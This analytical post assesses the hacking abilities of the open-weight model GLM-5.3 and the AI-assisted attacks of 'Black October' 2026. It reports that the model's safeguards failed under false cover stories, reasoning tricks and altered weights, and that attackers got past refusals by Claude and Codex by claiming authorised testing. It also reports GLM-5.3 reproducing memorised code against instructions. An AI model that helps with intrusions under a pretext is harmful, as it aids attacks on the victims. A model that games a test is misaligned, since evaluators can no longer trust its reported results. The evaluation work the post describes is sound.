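CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks, but about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but it sells no models. The four-month estimate also fits the dates, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

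Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the company was also considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to make a free competitor look dangerous. But one of its main tests was ExploitBench, which other organisations also use.

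On that test, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 1.5-point difference would be about 4.6 points. The real margin is probably wider, because ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so Anthropic presumably tried each one ten times, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

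The two models therefore perform about equally well on this test. This result doesn't put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models, which had achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the tasks in the joint British and American tests in July.

Anthropic also used an internal test of 100 tasks taken from open-source software. GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four of them and Mythos Preview in six, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in none. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the other results.

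In a third exercise, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. It found several in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in API fees. Experts chose these targets and could tell when the model was going wrong, so the results are better evidence about skilled attackers than about beginners.

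GLM-5.3's safeguards did badly in Anthropic's simulations. The model took part in harmful work in 64% of tests when the prompt gave it a false cover story, in 92% when Anthropic used a trick that interfered with its reasoning, and in 100% after Anthropic altered its weights to weaken its refusals. ITmedia cautions that these percentages come from different test conditions. Altering the weights cost about $4,400 in computing and left the model's other abilities nearly intact, but an attacker would have little reason to pay for it when lying to the model usually works.

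Anthropic reported that Claude, with its safeguards on, did none of the harmful work under the same conditions. This comparison is useful for the trick prompts but doesn't apply to altered weights, because the public can't alter Claude's weights.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published its results in October. It tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each requiring many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. This gap looks much wider than the one in Anthropic's tests, probably because open models fall further behind on long tasks and because Astra is newer than Mythos Preview.

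In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had memorised much of the original code, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so comparisons between models may still hold. But tests on well-known software probably exaggerate how well any model would do on private code it has never seen. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings.

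Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, got a result much like Anthropic's browser attack. It used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, even if the user didn't click on anything. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

The security company Hacktron found that open models were weaker at a different task, adapting an existing attack on web servers to a new target. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that frontier models did this within hours, but the open models Hacktron tested did not succeed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

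### Black October

In October 2026, so many serious security flaws and break-ins became public that some people in the field began calling the month "Black October". Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly number of disclosed flaws during the year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a rise in reported flaws doesn't mean that successful attacks have risen at the same rate.

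The most alarming disclosure concerned two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Together known as PHP2Shell, the flaws could let a stranger take over a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that defenders had found them with AI, one team using OpenAI's models and another, at Google's security company Wiz, using in-house ones. Details leaked before the fix was ready on 21 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and millions afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*.

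Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. Hacktron describes a campaign that took over 24 firewalls, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's computers but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack. Another flaw disclosed that week, in the software-development platform GitLab, had the highest possible severity rating, but two weeks later nobody had publicly reported an attack using it.

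AI had a clearer role in several other attacks. Many of the attackers used Cairn or ARTEX, free programs that let an AI model plan an intrusion and carry it out one step at a time. ARTEX's developer intended it for authorised security testing. It doesn't include a model, so the user has to connect one.

| Case | Reported result | Model that investigators named |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn operations, August and September | Broke into 10 of at least 19 organisations | Open-weight: GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek models |
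| Company websites, from 25 September | Broke into more than 100 of over 1,200 sites | Apparently DeepSeek (open-weight) and Claude Code, but uncertain |
| South Korean banks | Exposed personal data of about 67,000 people | Claude Code, the tool of a closed developer |
| ConnectWise, October | Tried to sign in to over 2,250 customers' systems and compromised at least 162 | None |
| VAPOR PANDA, from 17 October | Attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine | Open-weight: DeepSeek |
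| French refrigeration, mid-October | Spoiled food at about 700 retail sites | None by French investigators |
| PHP2Shell, October | Took over 24 firewalls | None |

### Which models the attackers used

The Cairn operations, documented by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, are the strongest evidence so far that attackers have used open-weight models successfully. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that 13 of the 25 operations ran on GLM-5.2, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on V4 Pro. The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. They claimed the work was authorised, and none of the models refused. They reached more than a million members' records at an American teachers' union.

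Unit 42 believes one person or a small team carried out all these attacks, on 19 organisations within two weeks. The attackers mostly exploited old, familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and missing security updates. Unit 42 concluded that AI had let them try more targets but hadn't made the attacks more complex. The attackers also had some help, because one task came with passwords collected beforehand.

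An earlier Unit 42 investigation had found much less success. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), an agent running mainly on DeepSeek failed in every attack it made on its own, while the hacker using it succeeded three times by hand. The greater success in the later case may reflect better models, better software around them, easier targets or luck.

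Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the attacks on company websites, including that of the farm-equipment maker Deere. He estimated that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or $50 per successful break-in, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. He thought the hacker had used DeepSeek and Claude Code together, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says this is very difficult to determine.

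Claude Code, a program for running AI agents, can work with other companies' models. Z.ai, for example, used it to test GLM-5.3. Finding Claude Code on an attacker's computer therefore doesn't prove that the attacker used a Claude model. The same doubt applies to the case of the South Korean banks. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that, according to CrowdStrike, the suspect in that case had allegedly combined Claude Code with ARTEX.

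An earlier case is clearer evidence that closed models can also help criminals. In June, the research group OALABS described an amateur who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. His files contained more than 1,000 sessions. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but he got past the objections by claiming he was running an authorised exercise, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*.

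CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that Microsoft blamed a Chinese-linked group using ARTEX for the attack on ConnectWise, which provides IT services to other companies. Microsoft said that ARTEX can run any model but did not identify the one used. CrowdStrike did identify a model, DeepSeek, in the case of VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese espionage group, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Counts of compromised organisations differ widely. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives at least nine, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives about 140.

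The attacks on French refrigerators caused some of the most visible harm. Hackers turned up the temperature of refrigerators in supermarkets and butcher shops at night, spoiling food worth millions of euros. On 9 November the French cybersecurity agency blamed Iranian military hackers, citing their digital infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. Iran denied responsibility, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

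Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He gave no public technical evidence. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained about this in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, and although it has an obvious interest in the matter, the complaint is fair. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that AI could have done the job by using it to build working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. Their result makes Bessent's claim plausible, but it also suggests that the refrigerators were easy targets.

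None of these investigations named GLM-5.3.

### Rented models and private copies

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX around the world since at least August. Attacker-controlled ARTEX systems mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards for requests that looked like security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

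This is good evidence that attackers like these models, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights enabled the attacks. DeepSeek and other companies also sell access to the same models through APIs. Amazon's researchers watched attackers in one ARTEX campaign steal other people's access keys and use them to pay for AI that looked for more keys. Those requests must have gone through hosted services, which could have blocked them.

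In 2025, the Russian group APT28 was already using malware that got its commands from an open-weight model while running. The malware sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen through Hugging Face's API, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025).

Duties on hosts would therefore help most if attackers mainly rent their models. Unit 42's findings, as Help Net Security reports them, don't show whether the people behind the Cairn operations rented theirs.

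### Lambert's argument and the warnings he was answering

In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes the open-model newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public sign of change. He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up. He thought people who warned about open weights had effectively predicted unprecedented damage to computer infrastructure, and were likely to be wrong.

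Lambert reconsidered on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which quotes some of the warnings he had in mind. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if abilities like Mythos's spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain access to unknown flaws in nearly all software, and predicted chaos. Lambert considered Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable.

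Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but wrote that he was nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to people who had described a period of instability in sensible terms. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. But he thought that people are good at muddling through, and noted that finding a flaw, as Epoch did in Firefox, is only one step in an attack.

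Other warnings were more specific and easier to check. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws and that the risk of large-scale disruption would grow. The prediction about unpatched flaws looks right so far. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expected criminals to manage teams of hacking agents on privately run models. The Cairn operations fit the part about agents. On 21 October, Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether there might be "internet lockdowns in a couple of months".

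Investigators' findings so far look more like Lambert's acceleration than Wiblin's disaster. Small teams attack far more targets than before, mostly through ordinary weaknesses, and the internet still works. The largest reported loss was the theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). Lambert points out that the crypto industry has a very long history of such thefts, so they are a poor guide to what AI has changed.

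His argument about April is weaker. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing for almost five months. Repairs were slow, but a release in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had started making them. So even if the August release was manageable, one in April might not have been.

### Why few attributed attacks prove little

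Evidence of attacks using an open-weight model can take months to become public. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, attackers used the model in August and September, and Unit 42's findings appeared in the news on 12 November, almost five months after publication. With the same delay, the first well-documented attack using GLM-5.3 would become public in late January 2027. GLM-5.2 is only one case, but it suggests that Lambert's first verdict, after little more than a month, came too early.

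A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers have used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack. If they have, suppose there is only a 20% chance that an investigator would have publicly identified the model by now. The chance of hearing nothing is then 80% if an attack happened and 100% if it didn't. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to

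(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The cases that come to light also aren't typical. Fagerland found his hackers because they had left their control panels open to the internet. Unit 42 found the DeepSeek user because his AI agent had misconfigured a file server, and OALABS got the amateur's files because he had stored them on a server owned by someone its researchers knew. Careful attackers don't make these mistakes, and they may be more likely to run a private copy. Misuse of private copies could therefore be more common than the known cases suggest.

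The increase in attacks is equally weak evidence against open weights. ARTEX appeared in July, shortly before GLM-5.3, and it works with closed models too. Closed models also improved over the same months, and attackers learned from defenders' disclosures about flaws they might not have found themselves. Some attackers who used GLM-5.2 could presumably have carried out their attacks with Claude, as the amateur did, so only part of the harm they caused counts as marginal risk.

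### Data that would settle it

Investigators could start by reporting where the attackers' requests went. The settings of an ARTEX or Cairn system should show whether it used the developer's API, another host or a private server, and often which version of the model. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX systems by early November. If investigators checked 400 of them at random and found that 10% used private servers, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, though the sample would not include attackers who hid their systems.

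Hosts have the rest of the evidence. Researchers could estimate s, the share of misusers who switch to a model without a gate, if DeepSeek, Z.ai and the companies that host their models reported how many accounts they had closed for hacking and whether the same attackers carried on elsewhere.

Researchers could also replay recorded attacks against copies of the original targets, giving the same instructions to GLM-5.3, older open models, and closed models with their usual safeguards on. Publishing GLM-5.3 added little to those attacks if the closed models did nearly as well as it did, and a lot if the closed models refused and the older open models failed.

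Insurers and police could count successful attacks by type, before and after August. Earlier open models could already exploit weak passwords, but Anthropic's and Epoch's tests suggest that they mostly could not produce new attacks on browsers. If both kinds of attack increase at the same rate, tools such as ARTEX are a likelier explanation than the release of GLM-5.3. If browser attacks increase much faster, especially if investigators trace them to private copies of the model, that would be strong evidence that the release caused harm.
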